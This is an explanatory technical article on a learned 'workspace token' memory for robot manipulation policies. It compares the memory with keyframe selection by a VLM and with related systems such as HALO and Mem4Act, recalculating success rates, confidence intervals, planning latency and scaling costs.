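$$\left(\tfrac{5}{6}\right)^5 \times \tfrac{1}{6} \approx 0.067$$

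or about 7%, compared with a third in DrawerRecall.

In DrawerRecall and CubeDrop, the robot only has to keep track of what happens in front of the camera. In BalanceBar, it also has to learn from its own first lift, which makes the bar tilt. Only the second lift counts, and the bar has to come up level. The team calls this kind of learning *in-context adaptation*, a term from work on language models for adjusting to new information in the input without further training.

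HalfAndHalf is the real-world counterpart of CubeDrop. The cubes are four centimetres wide, and a single fixed external camera films the table. The team recorded 75 demonstrations for each of four starting arrangements, some with two cubes and some with four. They ran the tests from just one of these arrangements, which had two cubes in the middle column. A Diffusion Policy without added memory succeeded in about half of its attempts. In the other half, it put both cubes in the right-hand box because it had no record of the starting arrangement.

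Because the tests used only one arrangement, a policy that always put the last cube in the left-hand box would pass every test without remembering anything. Only attempts that started with four cubes could reveal this. The even split in the memoryless policy's results suggests that the demonstrations don't teach such a habit. Still, a few attempts from each of the other arrangements would have ruled it out and shown whether the robot could keep track of four cubes as well as two.

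### The three competing systems

All the competitors are Diffusion Policies that receive camera images directly, but each receives a different set of images. The simplest gets the current image and the previous one. Another gets a *spaced history*, which consists of past images selected at regular intervals, going back far enough to include what the robot needs. With one image every three seconds, for example, a 30-second attempt would give the policy about ten images instead of 600. The team used spacing because the policy that received every past image never succeeded. The interval has to be short enough to capture every important event, but a shorter interval gives the policy more images to process.

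The third competitor is the Keyframe method, in which a VLM picks the past images while the robot is working. It uses Qwen3-VL, the same model that labels events for the Workspace Model, so neither system has the advantage of a better VLM for finding events. The systems differ in when the VLM runs, how they clean up its answers, and whether the policy receives images or a token.

The Keyframe method takes its main idea from Sobol Mark and colleagues but isn't their system. Their system called Gemini once a second, while the Keyframe method queries a local model every tenth of a second in BalanceBar, every quarter of a second in CubeDrop and every three quarters of a second in DrawerRecall. The original robot also had two arms and four cameras. The original system's results on other tasks can't be compared with the Keyframe method's, and the Keyframe method's score doesn't show how the original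 would have done on these tasks.

The length of the action chunk may matter too. Sobol Mark and colleagues compared policies that received a history of images and predicted either 10 or 50 commands at a time. They measured how well each policy's internal features revealed the number of buttons pressed so far. When the policies moved from demonstrations to their own attempts, this measure worsened 7.2-fold with short chunks but only 2.9-fold with long ones. Success rates also fell with short chunks. Predicting 50 commands helped even when the robot carried out only 10 of them before planning again, which suggests the benefit comes from what the network has to learn in training.

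The policies in the simulated Workspace tests predict 16 commands. If the systems with longer histories also predicted 16, predicting more might have improved them. But those 16 commands cover 0.8 seconds, close to the one second that 50 commands covered on Sobol Mark and colleagues' real robot. Their experiment doesn't show whether the benefit comes from the number of commands or the length of time they cover, so it's unclear whether 16 is too few.

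In other respects, the comparison favoured the competitors. Dashora and colleagues tuned them separately for each task but used very similar settings for the Workspace Model throughout. On the real arm, the spaced-history policy and the Keyframe method had trouble picking up the cubes with only the fixed camera, reaching between two cubes or closing the gripper at the wrong height. So the team gave both a second camera on the robot's wrist, which improved their results somewhat, while the Workspace Model used only the fixed camera.

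### From the average to the separate tasks

The Workspace Model succeeded in 91.5% of attempts, averaged over the four tasks, and the Keyframe method in 66.8%. The Workspace Model had the highest success rate on every task. Its simulated scores were 92% in CubeDrop, 100% in DrawerRecall and 89% in BalanceBar, according to the figures the team gives when it compares ways of training the memory. Assuming that these are the same results that went into the average, its score on the real arm follows by calculation:

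$$4 \times 91.5 - (92 + 100 + 89) = 366 - 281 = 85$$

That is 17 successes in 20 attempts. No other result fits, because 16 successes would give an average of 90.25% and 18 would give 92.75%.

The published uncertainty supports this. The team gives the average as 91.5% ± 2.2. If a robot's true success rate is *p*, the *standard error* of the rate measured in *n* attempts is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. This is the typical distance between the measured rate and the true one. For an average of four independent rates, the squared errors add up, and the square root of their sum is divided by four:

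$$\frac{1}{4}\sqrt{\frac{0.92 \times 0.08}{100} + \frac{1 \times 0}{100} + \frac{0.89 \times 0.11}{100} + \frac{0.85 \times 0.15}{20}} \approx 0.022$$

The result matches the published 2.2 percentage points, so the "±" evidently means one standard error. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors on each side, so it runs from roughly 87% to 96% for the Workspace Model. For the Keyframe method, which has a standard error of 3.2 points, it runs from roughly 61% to 73%.

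The real arm accounts for nearly four fifths of the sum under the square root, because 20 attempts say much less than 100. Each task also has an interval of its own. The usual shortcut of doubling the standard error works badly for small samples and for rates near 100%. In DrawerRecall it would give an error of zero, as if 100 successes proved that the robot could never fail. The *Wilson interval* avoids this by including every true rate *p* that is compatible with the measured rate $\hat p$:

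$$|\hat p - p| \le 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For the Workspace Model, this gives the following intervals:

| Task | Successes | 95% interval (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| CubeDrop | 92 of 100 | 85% to 96% |
| DrawerRecall | 100 of 100 | 96% to 100% |
| BalanceBar | 89 of 100 | 81% to 94% |
| HalfAndHalf (real arm) | 17 of 20 (calculated) | 64% to 95% |

On the real arm, the Workspace Model's failure rate might be as low as one in 20 or higher than one in three. But 20 attempts are enough to show that it wasn't choosing the last cube's box at random. A policy that did so and made no other mistakes would succeed half the time, and would reach 17 or more successes in 20 attempts only about once in 800 tests.

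The Workspace Model's lead over the Keyframe method on the real arm is harder to determine, but the Keyframe method's average and standard error narrow the range. Its average of 66.8% means that its four scores add up to 267. If the team calculated its standard error in the same way, a value of 3.2 is possible only if the method succeeded in 7 to 15 of its 20 attempts on the real arm. The Workspace Model's lead there would then be between two and ten attempts. Luck could easily explain a lead of two but would be unlikely to explain a lead of ten.

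The same calculation gives the Keyframe method an average success rate between 64% and 77% over the three simulated tasks, compared with 94% for the Workspace Model. Most of the firm evidence for the Workspace Model's advantage therefore comes from simulation, where each system made 300 attempts.

### Luck in training

The overall lead is 24.7 percentage points. Its standard error combines those of the two averages:

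$$\sqrt{2.2^2 + 3.2^2} \approx 3.9$$

The lead is more than six times its standard error, so luck in the test attempts can't explain it. But the standard error doesn't include variation between training runs, because the team trained each memory only once and reports no repeated training of the policies. More test attempts with the same networks would shrink the standard error but wouldn't measure this variation.

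It is possible to work out how much variation it would take to put the result in doubt. Suppose that retraining changed each method's success rate on each task by a typical 10 percentage points, independently of the other tasks. That would add an error of 10/√4 = 5 points to each four-task average, and the standard error of the lead would become

$$\sqrt{2.2^2 + 3.2^2 + 5^2 + 5^2} \approx 8.1$$

The lead would still be about three times its standard error, so the Workspace Model's better average is fairly robust, even with one training run. The ranking on a single task is less certain, since a variation of 10 points could reverse a small lead. The difference between 92% in CubeDrop and 89% in BalanceBar also doesn't support a strong conclusion.

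These intervals don't account for changes in conditions. The robot attempted the tasks shown in the demonstrations, and the real arm started from an arrangement for which it had 75 demonstrations. The 85% success rate applies to that arrangement of cubes, boxes and camera, and could be quite different on another table.

### How long does a plan take?

To compare speed, Dashora and colleagues measured the average time each system took to process the observations from the previous action chunk and plan the next one. In simulation, each plan covers 400 milliseconds of movement. The last two columns of this table are calculated from the team's measurements. The final column assumes that the arm stands still during planning and that an attempt with 30 seconds of movement requires 75 plans.

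| System | Time per plan | Share of 400 ms | Waiting per 30 s of movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two recent images | 41.3 ms | 10% | 3.1 s |
| Spaced history | 41.3 ms | 10% | 3.1 s |
| Workspace Model, all optimisations | 49.2 ms | 12% | 3.7 s |
| Workspace Model, images in batches | 52.9 ms | 13% | 4.0 s |
| Workspace Model, no optimisations | 94.9 ms | 24% | 7.1 s |
| Keyframe method, images in batches | 199.5 ms | 50% | 15.0 s |
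| Keyframe method, no optimisations | 302 ms | 76% | 22.7 s |

With all its optimisations, the Workspace Model takes only 7.9 milliseconds longer than a policy without memory. Processing the eight new images together provides most of the speedup, saving 42 milliseconds, and the KV cache saves another 3.7 milliseconds. The spaced-history policy's weakness is its success rate, since it is as fast as the policy with two images.

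The Keyframe method takes about four times as long as the Workspace Model when each runs in its fastest version. The ratio is 3.8 if both process images in batches and neither uses the KV cache, and 3.2 without any optimisations. Most of the Workspace Model's advantage therefore remains without the optimisations. Dashora and colleagues don't name the processor they used, so another laboratory is more likely to reproduce the ratios than the times in milliseconds.

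A single average also hides differences between tasks. The Keyframe method queries the VLM every second step in BalanceBar, or four times per chunk, but only every 15 steps in DrawerRecall, or about once every two chunks. During its 65-second pause after the one event in DrawerRecall, it should be nearly as fast as a policy without memory. The delay is therefore probably longest in tasks where the system must watch closely for a brief event.

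### From planning time to reaction time

Planning four times as fast doesn't make the robot react four times as fast, because the arm first carries out the commands it already has. Suppose that someone moves a cube just after the camera has taken the image for a new plan. The arm spends *L* milliseconds computing that plan and 400 milliseconds carrying it out. Only then does it take a new image, and it needs another *L* milliseconds to plan from it. The longest delay before the arm responds is

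$$L + 400 + L = 400 + 2L$$

This comes to 498 milliseconds for the Workspace Model, 799 for the Keyframe method and 483 for a policy without memory. The Keyframe method takes 1.6 times as long to react as the Workspace Model, although it takes about four times as long to plan. If the arm planned again after every command, the 400 milliseconds would shrink to 50, and the delays would be 148 milliseconds for the Workspace Model and 449 for the Keyframe method. A short planning time therefore helps most when the robot plans often. However, a robot that used the Workspace Model and planned after every command would spend about as much time computing as moving.

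In simulation, either system could avoid the waiting by computing the next plan while the arm moves. There may be less time for this on the real arm. The team recorded its demonstrations at 50 commands a second. If the policy ran at that rate and carried out eight commands per plan, each plan would last 160 milliseconds. The Workspace Model would finish computing the next plan with more than 100 milliseconds to spare, but the Keyframe method would need about 40 milliseconds more than it had. The Keyframe method could make up the difference by carrying out more of each plan, but it would then rely on an older image for longer.

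A separate controller runs below the policy on the real arm. The policy's commands specify where the gripper should be, and the controller turns each one into motor torques, 1,000 times a second:

$$\tau = J^\top M_x(q)\left[K_p e - K_d \dot e\right] + N^\top \tau_0$$

Here $\tau$ is the set of joint torques and *e* is the difference between the gripper's target and actual position and orientation. The term with $K_p$ pulls the gripper towards the target like a spring, and the term with $K_d$ damps the movement so that the gripper doesn't overshoot. $M_x$ accounts for the arm's inertia in its current posture *q*, and $J^\top$ converts the force needed at the gripper into torques at the joints. The last term adjusts the arm's posture without disturbing the gripper.

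This controller is equally fast whichever memory system the policy uses. It can hold the gripper steady if someone nudges the arm, even while the policy is still planning. But it has no camera input, so it can't respond when a cube moves. The policy has to make a new plan for that, so the arm's reaction time depends on how long planning takes.

Shipps presents quick responses to a changing environment as a main benefit of the method, but none of the four tasks tests this directly. The cubes lie still until the arm picks them up, the drawers stay shut, and the second robot in DrawerRecall has finished its work before the tested arm has to choose. A fair test would need something like a rolling ball or a person who moves a cube during a grasp.

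The simulated tests may have paused while each policy computed, as the walking test with GPT-6 Astra did. If so, the Keyframe method's lower success rate in them must have a cause other than slow planning.

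## Why did the small memory do better than a large model picking frames?

Dashora and colleagues offer three explanations for why the Workspace Model unexpectedly outperformed the Keyframe method: extra input images make the policy's movements less precise, images picked at exact moments make it brittle, and the workspace token changes smoothly while a set of images changes abruptly. Their data support some of these explanations better than others. The data also point to a simpler cause, that Qwen3-VL often misjudges events while the robot is working.

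### The right drawer and a missed handle

The team sorted the failures in simulation into two kinds. In a memory failure, the robot carries out a movement properly but chooses the wrong one, such as pressing the button after three cubes. In a control failure, it bungles the movement itself, for example by closing the gripper beside a block. Each cell gives the share of memory failures, then the share of control failures:

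| System | BalanceBar | DrawerRecall | CubeDrop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace Model | 0% / 100% | No failures | 100% / 0% |
| Two recent images | 88% / 12% | 71% / 19% | 100% / 0% |
| Spaced history | 0% / 100% | 50% / 50% | 100% / 0% |
| Keyframe method | 0% / 100% | 0% / 100% | 100% / 0% |

These percentages are shares of each system's failures, not of its attempts. In BalanceBar, the Workspace Model failed 11 of 100 attempts, and its entry for control is 100% because all 11 were bungled lifts. The Keyframe method's entry is also 100%, but the number of lifts it bungled can't be worked out from that percentage.

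In DrawerRecall, the spaced-history policy often reached for the correct drawer but narrowly missed the handle. The Keyframe method did this too, and sometimes froze while opening the drawer. Dashora and colleagues conclude that both policies had the information they needed, but that the extra images, which give a network more spurious correlations to learn, made their movements less precise.

The best evidence for this comes from tests on the real arm. With only the fixed camera, the two-image policy could pick up the cubes, but both policies that received older images had trouble grasping them and sometimes aimed 8 to 10 centimetres too high. The older images are the obvious difference between these systems.

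DrawerRecall fits less well. Suppose that the two-image policy picks one of the three drawers at random. Among the attempts in which it moves properly, it then opens a wrong drawer twice as often as the right one, so it has half as many successes as memory failures. Let *k* be the number of attempts, out of 100, that make up one percent of its failures. The published shares add up to only 90%, and Dashora and colleagues don't account for the missing tenth, so it needs a term of its own:

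$$71k + 19k + 10k + \tfrac{71}{2}k = 100 \quad\Rightarrow\quad k \approx 0.74$$

That gives about 14 control failures in 100 attempts, or 21 if the missing tenth were control failures too. The Workspace Model had none. A policy with no old images therefore seems to have had more control failures on this task than the Workspace Model, so the number of images can't explain the whole difference.

Part of the Workspace Model's lead could also come from better image features rather than better memory. It starts from DINOv3's features, whereas the competitors use an ordinary convolutional network, and Dashora and colleagues report no test in which the competitors received DINOv3's features too. But the two-image policy, which used the ordinary network, was the best of all the systems at picking up cubes in CubeDrop.

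In CubeDrop, the team classified every system's failures as memory failures, but in the appendix they describe the spaced-history policy and the Keyframe method missing grasps. Both can be true if the robot missed, tried again and then pressed the button at the wrong time. A missed grasp could also cause the wrong count, because Qwen3-VL checks only whether the gripper is above the bowl, not whether a cube has fallen. The two categories describe how an attempt ended, which isn't always what caused it to fail.

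Other experiments suggest that a few old images don't always do much harm. Sobol Mark and colleagues found that policies with a plain history of images often missed grasps or stalled after opening a drawer, while those with selected keyframes recovered more reliably from a failed grasp. In a simulated task of entering a given four-digit code, their keyframe policy beat one that received the exact number of buttons pressed so far. The researchers suggest that the images may be easier to learn from than the number alone.

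The harm also depends on how the images enter the policy. In *RoboMME*, the paper that introduced the benchmark of 16 simulated memory tasks, Dai, Fu and colleagues (2026) built 14 versions of the VLA π0.5 with different memories. One version received evenly spaced past images alongside its current ones and succeeded in 30.7% of attempts. Another used past images chosen the same way to rescale and shift values inside the part of the network that produces movements, and succeeded in 44.5%. A better way of feeding in the images might have helped the Keyframe method too.

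### When every remembered image is perfectly timed

Dashora and colleagues' second explanation is a problem with the timing of the images, which they call *aliasing*. If a policy always receives the image from exactly the same stage of an event, it trains on a very narrow range of remembered images, and a slightly different one can cause it to make mistakes.

To examine this, they trained the Keyframe policy with perfect event times and also gave it perfect times when it was acting. It still made mistakes. They then shifted the event times at random during training:

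$$\tilde t_e = t_e + \delta_e$$

Here $t_e$ is the true time of an event, $\delta_e$ is a random shift with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the policy receives the image from the shifted time $\tilde t_e$. Moderate shifts raised the success rate considerably, and larger ones lowered it again.

A moderate shift in time gives the policy slightly different images of the same event. The drawer is a little more or less open, or the gripper is slightly nearer the bowl, so the policy has to rely on what the images have in common. This helps even when the times are perfect at deployment, because the robot's own movements never exactly repeat a demonstration. With very large shifts, the images vary too much for a few hundred demonstrations to cover. Some may also miss the event altogether, since an image from two seconds too late may show a closed drawer.

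The Keyframe method already has some of this variation, since Qwen3-VL labels its training recordings and doesn't always choose the same moment. The team measured a natural $\sigma$ of about 10.1, which is half a second in simulation if the unit is time steps. Most of that variation must come from Qwen3-VL's answers rather than the interval between queries, because querying every 15 steps, the longest interval in the simulated tasks, would by itself produce a standard deviation of only $15/\sqrt{12} \approx 4.3$ steps.

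The most informative result is what happened when the policy trained on these imperfect labels received perfect event times at deployment. It succeeded about 96% of the time:

| Event times in training | Event times at deployment | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | Perfect | Imperfect |
| Perfect, with moderate random shifts | Perfect | Much better |
| Perfect, with large random shifts | Perfect | Lower again |
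| Chosen by Qwen3-VL | Perfect | About 96% |
| Chosen by Qwen3-VL | Chosen by Qwen3-VL during the task | Between 64% and 77% on average in simulation (calculated) |

The last two rows describe the same kind of policy, with the same sort of extra images in its input. With perfect event times, it reached 96%, which is higher than the Workspace Model's own scores in CubeDrop and BalanceBar, so the extra images alone do not ruin its movements. The comparison is rough, because the last row averages three tasks and the method's score varied between them. Still, much of the gap seems to come from unreliable detection during the task. Dashora and colleagues note that the Keyframe method's success depends on noisy labels in training and perfect ones at deployment.

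This is consistent with the failure table. In BalanceBar and DrawerRecall, the Keyframe method never chose wrongly, so its detector must usually have supplied an image that contained the necessary fact. But an image from an unusual moment could still disrupt the robot's movement, which would count as a control failure. In CubeDrop, one false detection is enough to make the count wrong.

### Would a better detector have closed the gap?

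The detector in these tests was the eight-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, with a written prompt and no training on the task. Dashora and colleagues did not try a stronger detector.

In Sobol Mark and colleagues' mug task, Gemini's errors and delay together lowered performance by only about ten percentage points. A stronger detector can therefore probably recover much of what the smaller one loses, at least on that task, but with a delay that the Workspace Model avoids.

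A larger model isn't necessarily a better judge, however. Dai and colleagues tested a memory made of short written instructions, each with the image coordinates of the object to handle. They changed only the source of the instructions:

| Source of the instructions | Success on RoboMME |
|---|---|
| The simulator's own records | 84.1% |
| Qwen3-VL with four billion parameters, fine-tuned on the tasks | 32.7% |
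| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted only | 11.6% |

The policy could evidently do most of the tasks when its instructions were right, but it lost most of that success when a VLM had to write them. The small model trained on the tasks did almost three times as well as Gemini, a much larger model that had not been trained on them. Dai and colleagues attribute Gemini's result to images unlike those it had learned from. A keyframe detector may lose less, because answering yes or no is easier than writing an instruction with coordinates. But in Sridhar and colleagues' MemER experiments, a fine-tuned model with seven billion parameters also beat GPT-5.

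The Workspace encoder must also detect events while the robot is working, because no VLM is available then to identify them. But it has the advantage of having been trained to do this on hundreds of recordings of one task, seen from one camera, while the Keyframe method relies on a general model given only a sentence of instructions. The encoder's lead may therefore owe as much to specialised training as to how the memory is stored.

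The team could settle this with a comparison that is still missing, in which a small network trained on Qwen3-VL's cleaned-up labels detects keyframes and the policy receives the selected images as before. If this system matched the Workspace Model, the token would have no advantage in accuracy. If it fell well short, the case against images would be much stronger.

### Smooth attention and smooth tokens

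Dashora and colleagues also think the Workspace Model did better because it smooths over small differences in timing. They support this with plots of the encoder's attention, the decoder's slots and the tokens.

The attention plot shows how strongly the encoder draws on each earlier time step, averaged over ten recordings. Attention can depend on how long ago a step occurred, so the team compared each score with the average for steps at the same distance from the present. The encoder spread its attention over neighbouring steps around an event instead of concentrating it on a single image. If an event happens a few steps early or late, mostly the same images still contribute to the token.

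Such a plot may not show what the network's output depends on. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested the link between attention and output in networks that classify text and answer questions about it. One network judged a film review to be negative while attending strongly to the word "waste". Jain and Wallace found very different attention weights, with the emphasis on "was", that left the prediction effectively unchanged. Across a large set of film reviews, the correlation between attention and a standard measure of each word's influence was only about 0.37, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

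Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had changed the attention weights separately from the network that computes them, so a trained model might never produce the altered weights. They also argued that attention can be one explanation of an output without being the only one. According to *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024), some later researchers concluded that whether attention explains an output depends heavily on the task. The dispute concerns language, and many of the networks studied were of an older type than the Workspace encoder. Even so, Dashora and colleagues cite Jain and Wallace as a reason to distrust learned attention maps, and the same caution applies to their own plot.

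Attending to the whole past is also not always an advantage. Shah, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Retrieval in Visuomotor Policies for Long-Horizon Robot Control*, built HALO, a policy that searches up to eight minutes of its own past. Restricting the search to the few most relevant entries raised its success rate by nine percentage points. Shah and colleagues argue that a policy drawing on everything also takes in the errors that accumulate as it acts. Unlike the Workspace Model, HALO uses one network both to search the past and to produce the movements, so its result doesn't refute Dashora and colleagues' account.

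HALO also trains on answers that large models prepared in advance. While learning to imitate the movements, the policy has to answer questions about earlier parts of a recording, such as where an object was. This raised success by seven points, so supervision about what to remember also helped in a system with deliberately narrow attention.

The plot of the decoder's slots, from the real-arm task, shows each slot's occupancy over a recording. Occupancy rises gradually during an event, and the team marked the moment it passed 0.5. These moments differ slightly from the times in the VLM's labels, but the images from both times look very alike and show the gripper dropping a cube into a box.

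The training objective would be expected to produce such a curve. Suppose that, among recordings that look the same at a certain stage, a share *q* of the labels place the event at or before that stage. If the decoder predicts an occupancy of $\beta$, its average penalty is

$$-q\ln\beta - (1-q)\ln(1-\beta)$$

This is smallest when $\beta = q$. As the gripper moves over the box, $q$ rises from 0 to 1, and so does the best prediction. The prediction passes 0.5 when half the labels mark the event as having happened, so a few early or late labels hardly shift that point. Dashora and colleagues describe the same effect as averaging over many recordings. This averaging is in addition to the median labelling, which has already removed much of the flicker from each recording.

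So the averaging does occur, but the plot doesn't show that it improves the robot's movements. The decoder is absent at deployment, so the policy receives only the tokens, not the occupancies. The last plot covers those tokens.

A token has hundreds of numbers, too many to plot directly, so the team used *principal-component analysis*, which keeps only the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. In the team's plot of one run of the task, the tokens change gradually over time. By contrast, the input of the Keyframe policy jumps whenever a new image enters its memory.

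Successive camera images are nearly identical, though, so almost any network would produce a fairly smooth path from them. The analysis also discards directions with little variation, so it could miss a small, sudden change in the token. The robot might need just such a change to stop fetching cubes once the fifth one drops.

All three plots are consistent with the explanation, but none of them tests it. A test would have to change the smoothness and keep everything else the same, for instance by training an encoder that can attend only to single moments, or by holding the token constant between events so that it changes in jumps. Workspace Models reports neither experiment.

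### How much of the picture should the memory keep?

Dashora and colleagues did run one experiment of this kind on a different question. They kept the Workspace Model's general design and changed what the decoder had to rebuild from the token. In one version, it predicted only the two coordinates of each point that MolmoPoint had marked. The standard version predicts the features of the patch at that point. In the third version, the decoder predicted the average of the features over the whole image. The success rates were as follows:

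| Target | CubeDrop | DrawerRecall | BalanceBar | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point | 63% | 100% | 88% | 84% |
| Patch | 92% | 100% | 89% | 94% |
| Whole image | 0% | 100% | 91% | 64% |

Nearly all the difference comes from CubeDrop. Every version succeeded every time in DrawerRecall, and the three-point spread in BalanceBar could easily be chance with 100 attempts. In CubeDrop, the patches beat the points by 29 percentage points, more than five times the standard error of that difference. The team trained each memory only once, so the exact size of the lead is uncertain, but an unlucky training run is unlikely to explain a fall from 92% to zero.

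A point is the most compact target. Dashora and colleagues attribute this version's weaker performance to missing detail, such as how a block is turned. Imprecise position probably isn't the cause, because a point locates the block more finely than a patch does.

The whole-image target has the opposite fault. It covers everything in view, but averaging 49 patches nearly erases any one of them. If the feature of the block's patch changes by an amount *d*, the average changes by only *d*/49, and the squared error that trains the token changes from

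$$d^2 \quad \text{to} \quad \left(\frac{d}{49}\right)^2 = \frac{d^2}{2401}$$

Training therefore does very little to make the token record where the block is. This makes the policy fail in CubeDrop, because the blocks appear in random places and the policy has no camera images of its own. In DrawerRecall, the robot mainly needs to know which of three drawers to open, and a rough summary of the scene is enough.

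The experiment also shows that good image features and a compact token are not enough to explain the small memory's advantage. All three versions start from DINOv3's features, use the same type of encoder and pass the policy a single learned vector, yet their results in CubeDrop range from 0% to 92%.

Other laboratories have also found that compressed memories can do very well or hardly help at all. Dai and colleagues tested six versions of π0.5 that compressed the past into a memory of fixed size, and none scored above 22.4%, compared with 17.9% for π0.5 without memory. These versions were trained without labels for what to keep, which may explain the poor results, although Dai and colleagues attribute them to unstable training. OpenDriveLab, a robotics research group, reports that NativeMEM, which also stores the past in learned tokens, averaged 98.7% on three tasks with real robots, compared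 with 30.7% for a short-memory version of MEM.

The whole-image version of the Workspace Model averaged 64% in simulation, about the same as the lower estimate for the Keyframe method, so the small memory no longer does better when its target is poorly chosen.

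## Would it work for longer jobs and general-purpose robots?

In the Workspace tests, the robot had to remember one kind of event at a time, and Dashora and colleagues trained a separate memory for each task. A general-purpose robot would have to keep track of many kinds of events over minutes or hours, often on jobs it hadn't been trained for.

### The cost of looking back

With three inputs per time step and 20 steps a second, the encoder receives 3,600 inputs a minute. Attention compares each input with itself and every earlier one, which takes $n(n+1)/2$ comparisons for *n* inputs. Doubling the length of a job therefore roughly quadruples the number:

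| Length of job | Inputs | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 3,600 | 6.5 million |
| 2 minutes | 7,200 | 26 million |
| 8 minutes | 28,800 | 415 million |
| 1 hour | 216,000 | 23 billion |

For short tasks, attending to earlier inputs adds little computation. If the encoder's vectors have *d* numbers, attending to *n* earlier inputs takes about $2nd$ multiplications per new input, and the rest of the layer takes about $8d^2$. The two are equal when $n = 4d$. With vectors of 768 numbers, that happens after 3,072 inputs, or 51 seconds. After that, attention takes up most of the computation for each new input.

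Dashora and colleagues name three remedies and already use one, the KV cache. With it, the work per plan grows only in proportion to the time elapsed. The total work over a job still grows with the square of the job's length, and the cache of the two-layer encoder would reach about 1.3 gigabytes after an hour. Caching doesn't help with training, because during training the encoder processes a whole recording at once.

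A recurrent encoder would update a fixed-size summary at every step, so its memory use and computation per step would stay constant. But the summary would have to retain each fact through thousands of updates, and the network couldn't go back to an old image that turned out to matter.

The remaining option is to divide the recording into blocks and allow attention only within each block. Using eight one-minute blocks reduces the number of comparisons from 415 million to 52 million. But a token in the last block then has no information about a cube that the robot dropped in the first block, unless another part of the network passes that information between blocks.

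The experiments with HALO, the policy that searches its own past, suggest how much such restrictions can cost. Shah and colleagues tested several ways of using the past on two simulated tasks, with 50 attempts at each:

| Use of the past | Fetch an object seen earlier | Put an object back where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network (LSTM) | 14% | 12% |
| Newer recurrent design (Mamba) | 20% | 18% |
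| Attention to a recent window | 13% | 16% |
| Attention at regular intervals | 20% | 28% |
| Attention to everything | 26% | 23% |
| Attention to the eight best matches (HALO without questions) | 42% | 29% |
| The same, with training on questions (HALO) | 64% | 32% |

The recurrent networks and the recent window did worse than attention to everything, although several of the gaps are small enough that they could be due to chance. Choosing moments by their content did better than choosing them by their position in time. But HALO still has to search the whole past, scoring every stored entry before it picks eight.

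HALO also saves computation more simply, by storing new entries only once every eight steps. Doing the same with the Workspace encoder would cut its inputs to an eighth and its comparisons to about a sixty-fourth. In simulation the arm plans only once every eight steps anyway, so it might lose little, though the encoder could miss an event shorter than 0.4 seconds if it happened between two images.

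### Eight slots and no forgetting

The decoder's eight slots limit how much the token learns to hold. The real-arm task already fills all eight when it starts with four cubes, because four slots go to the event patches and four to the patches at the cubes' starting positions.

Event patches accumulate, so a long job would run out of slots. The labelling rule keeps the earliest events, so the encoder would get no training on the latest ones. The Keyframe method instead drops its oldest image when its memory is full. Neither rule suits a robot that has to put away twenty dishes. Such a robot needs a record of what is finished, like the running summary in MEM, more than it needs a memory of any eight particular moments.

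Adding slots would be easy, since the working robot doesn't use the decoder. But one vector might not hold enough to rebuild fifty different patches, so a larger token, or several tokens, might be necessary.

### A new memory for every task

Each new task needs its own demonstrations, question, object names and labels, and then a new encoder and policy. Recording 272 demonstrations takes a little over two hours of robot time if each lasts 30 seconds, but 36 hours if each lasts eight minutes. The VLMs' labelling work grows only in proportion to the length of the recordings.

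The policy has no input for instructions, so if it had learned two tasks that begin with the same scene, nobody could tell it which one to carry out. Dashora and colleagues leave combining workspace tokens with general-purpose policies to future work. A VLA would accept instructions, but it has learned to act on images, so it would need further training to use the token.

A moving robot raises another difficulty. The camera in the real-arm test was fixed, so a patch's position in the image was enough to tell the left box from the right one. If the robot moves around, the same box appears in different parts of the image, and the token has to relate one view to another.

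The VLMs' labels may also miss things that matter for control, and HALO provides some examples. When the robot had to decide which way to go for a bottle of olive oil, HALO retrieved images of the bottle, but also images of places where the bottle often stood but was missing this time. In another task, HALO retrieved records of the robot's own movements, which may have shown which container an object came from.

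Dashora and colleagues suggest reinforcement learning as a correction. It could reward a memory for keeping such things, but after an eight-minute job, a single success or failure gives little information about which of the thousands of moments mattered.

### Learning to remember by answering questions

To produce HALO's training questions, an object detector and a small OpenAI model, GPT-4o-mini, first turn each demonstration into a written account of what happened and where things were. GPT-4o-mini then writes questions about randomly chosen moments, such as where the olive oil was in frame 58. A larger model, GPT-4o, checks the answers for correctness and relevance. The process discards about a fifth of the question-answer pairs, leaving 20,000 to 30,000 per task.

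During training, the error on these questions counts alongside the error on the movements:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{imitation}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{questions}}$$

Both parts of the training use the same memory search, so a search that finds the olive oil to answer a question can also find it to guide a movement. A person still describes each task but, unlike with the Workspace Model, doesn't have to choose one event and one or two objects in advance.

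HALO's longest task is to heat a stove for four, six or eight minutes, which requires the robot to remember when it started. HALO succeeded in 40% of attempts in simulation and 60% on a real robot. Over all tasks, it averaged 41% in simulation and 55% on real robots, compared with 36% on real robots for attention to everything. These rates are well below the Workspace Model's 91.5%, but the tasks are different and mostly longer, and HALO had only 50 to 100 demonstrations of each. Like the Workspace Model, HALO needs a separate network for every task.

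Shah and colleagues also tested an older design that, like the Workspace Model, compresses the whole history into a single vector. It averaged 34%, seven points below HALO but slightly above the 31% for HALO without the training questions. On the stove task, it matched the full HALO system. With 50 attempts per task, the seven-point gap is only about one and a half times its standard error. Compression into one vector therefore isn't an obvious handicap on these tasks, and the training questions may account for much of HALO's lead.

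One of HALO's results seems to count against training a memory before the policy. On the task of fetching an object, the network succeeded 64% of the time when it learned the questions and the movements together. When it learned the questions first, it succeeded only 44% of the time, hardly better than the 42% without any questions. Shah and colleagues think the network forgot what it had learned from the questions. The Workspace Model's encoder is frozen, so it can't forget in this way, but it also can't adapt to the policy.

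### One memory for many tasks

A different group from the one that tested GPT-6 Astra on RoboDojo added a memory to the VLA π0.5 (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, *Mem4Act*, October 2026). One policy learned all 16 tasks of the RoboMME benchmark, and another learned all nine tasks of RMBench, a set of simulated memory tasks for two-armed robots.

The memory has 512 vectors of 1,024 numbers each, nearly 700 times as many numbers as the largest workspace token. To build it, the system samples an image every half second or second, divides the history into 32 consecutive stretches, and assigns 16 of the vectors to each, so that one striking event can't occupy the whole memory. Two more layers repeat this with 16 and then 8 longer stretches, and finally all the vectors exchange information. When Zhang and colleagues let every vector attend to the whole history from the start, success on RoboMME fell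 from 50% to 33%.

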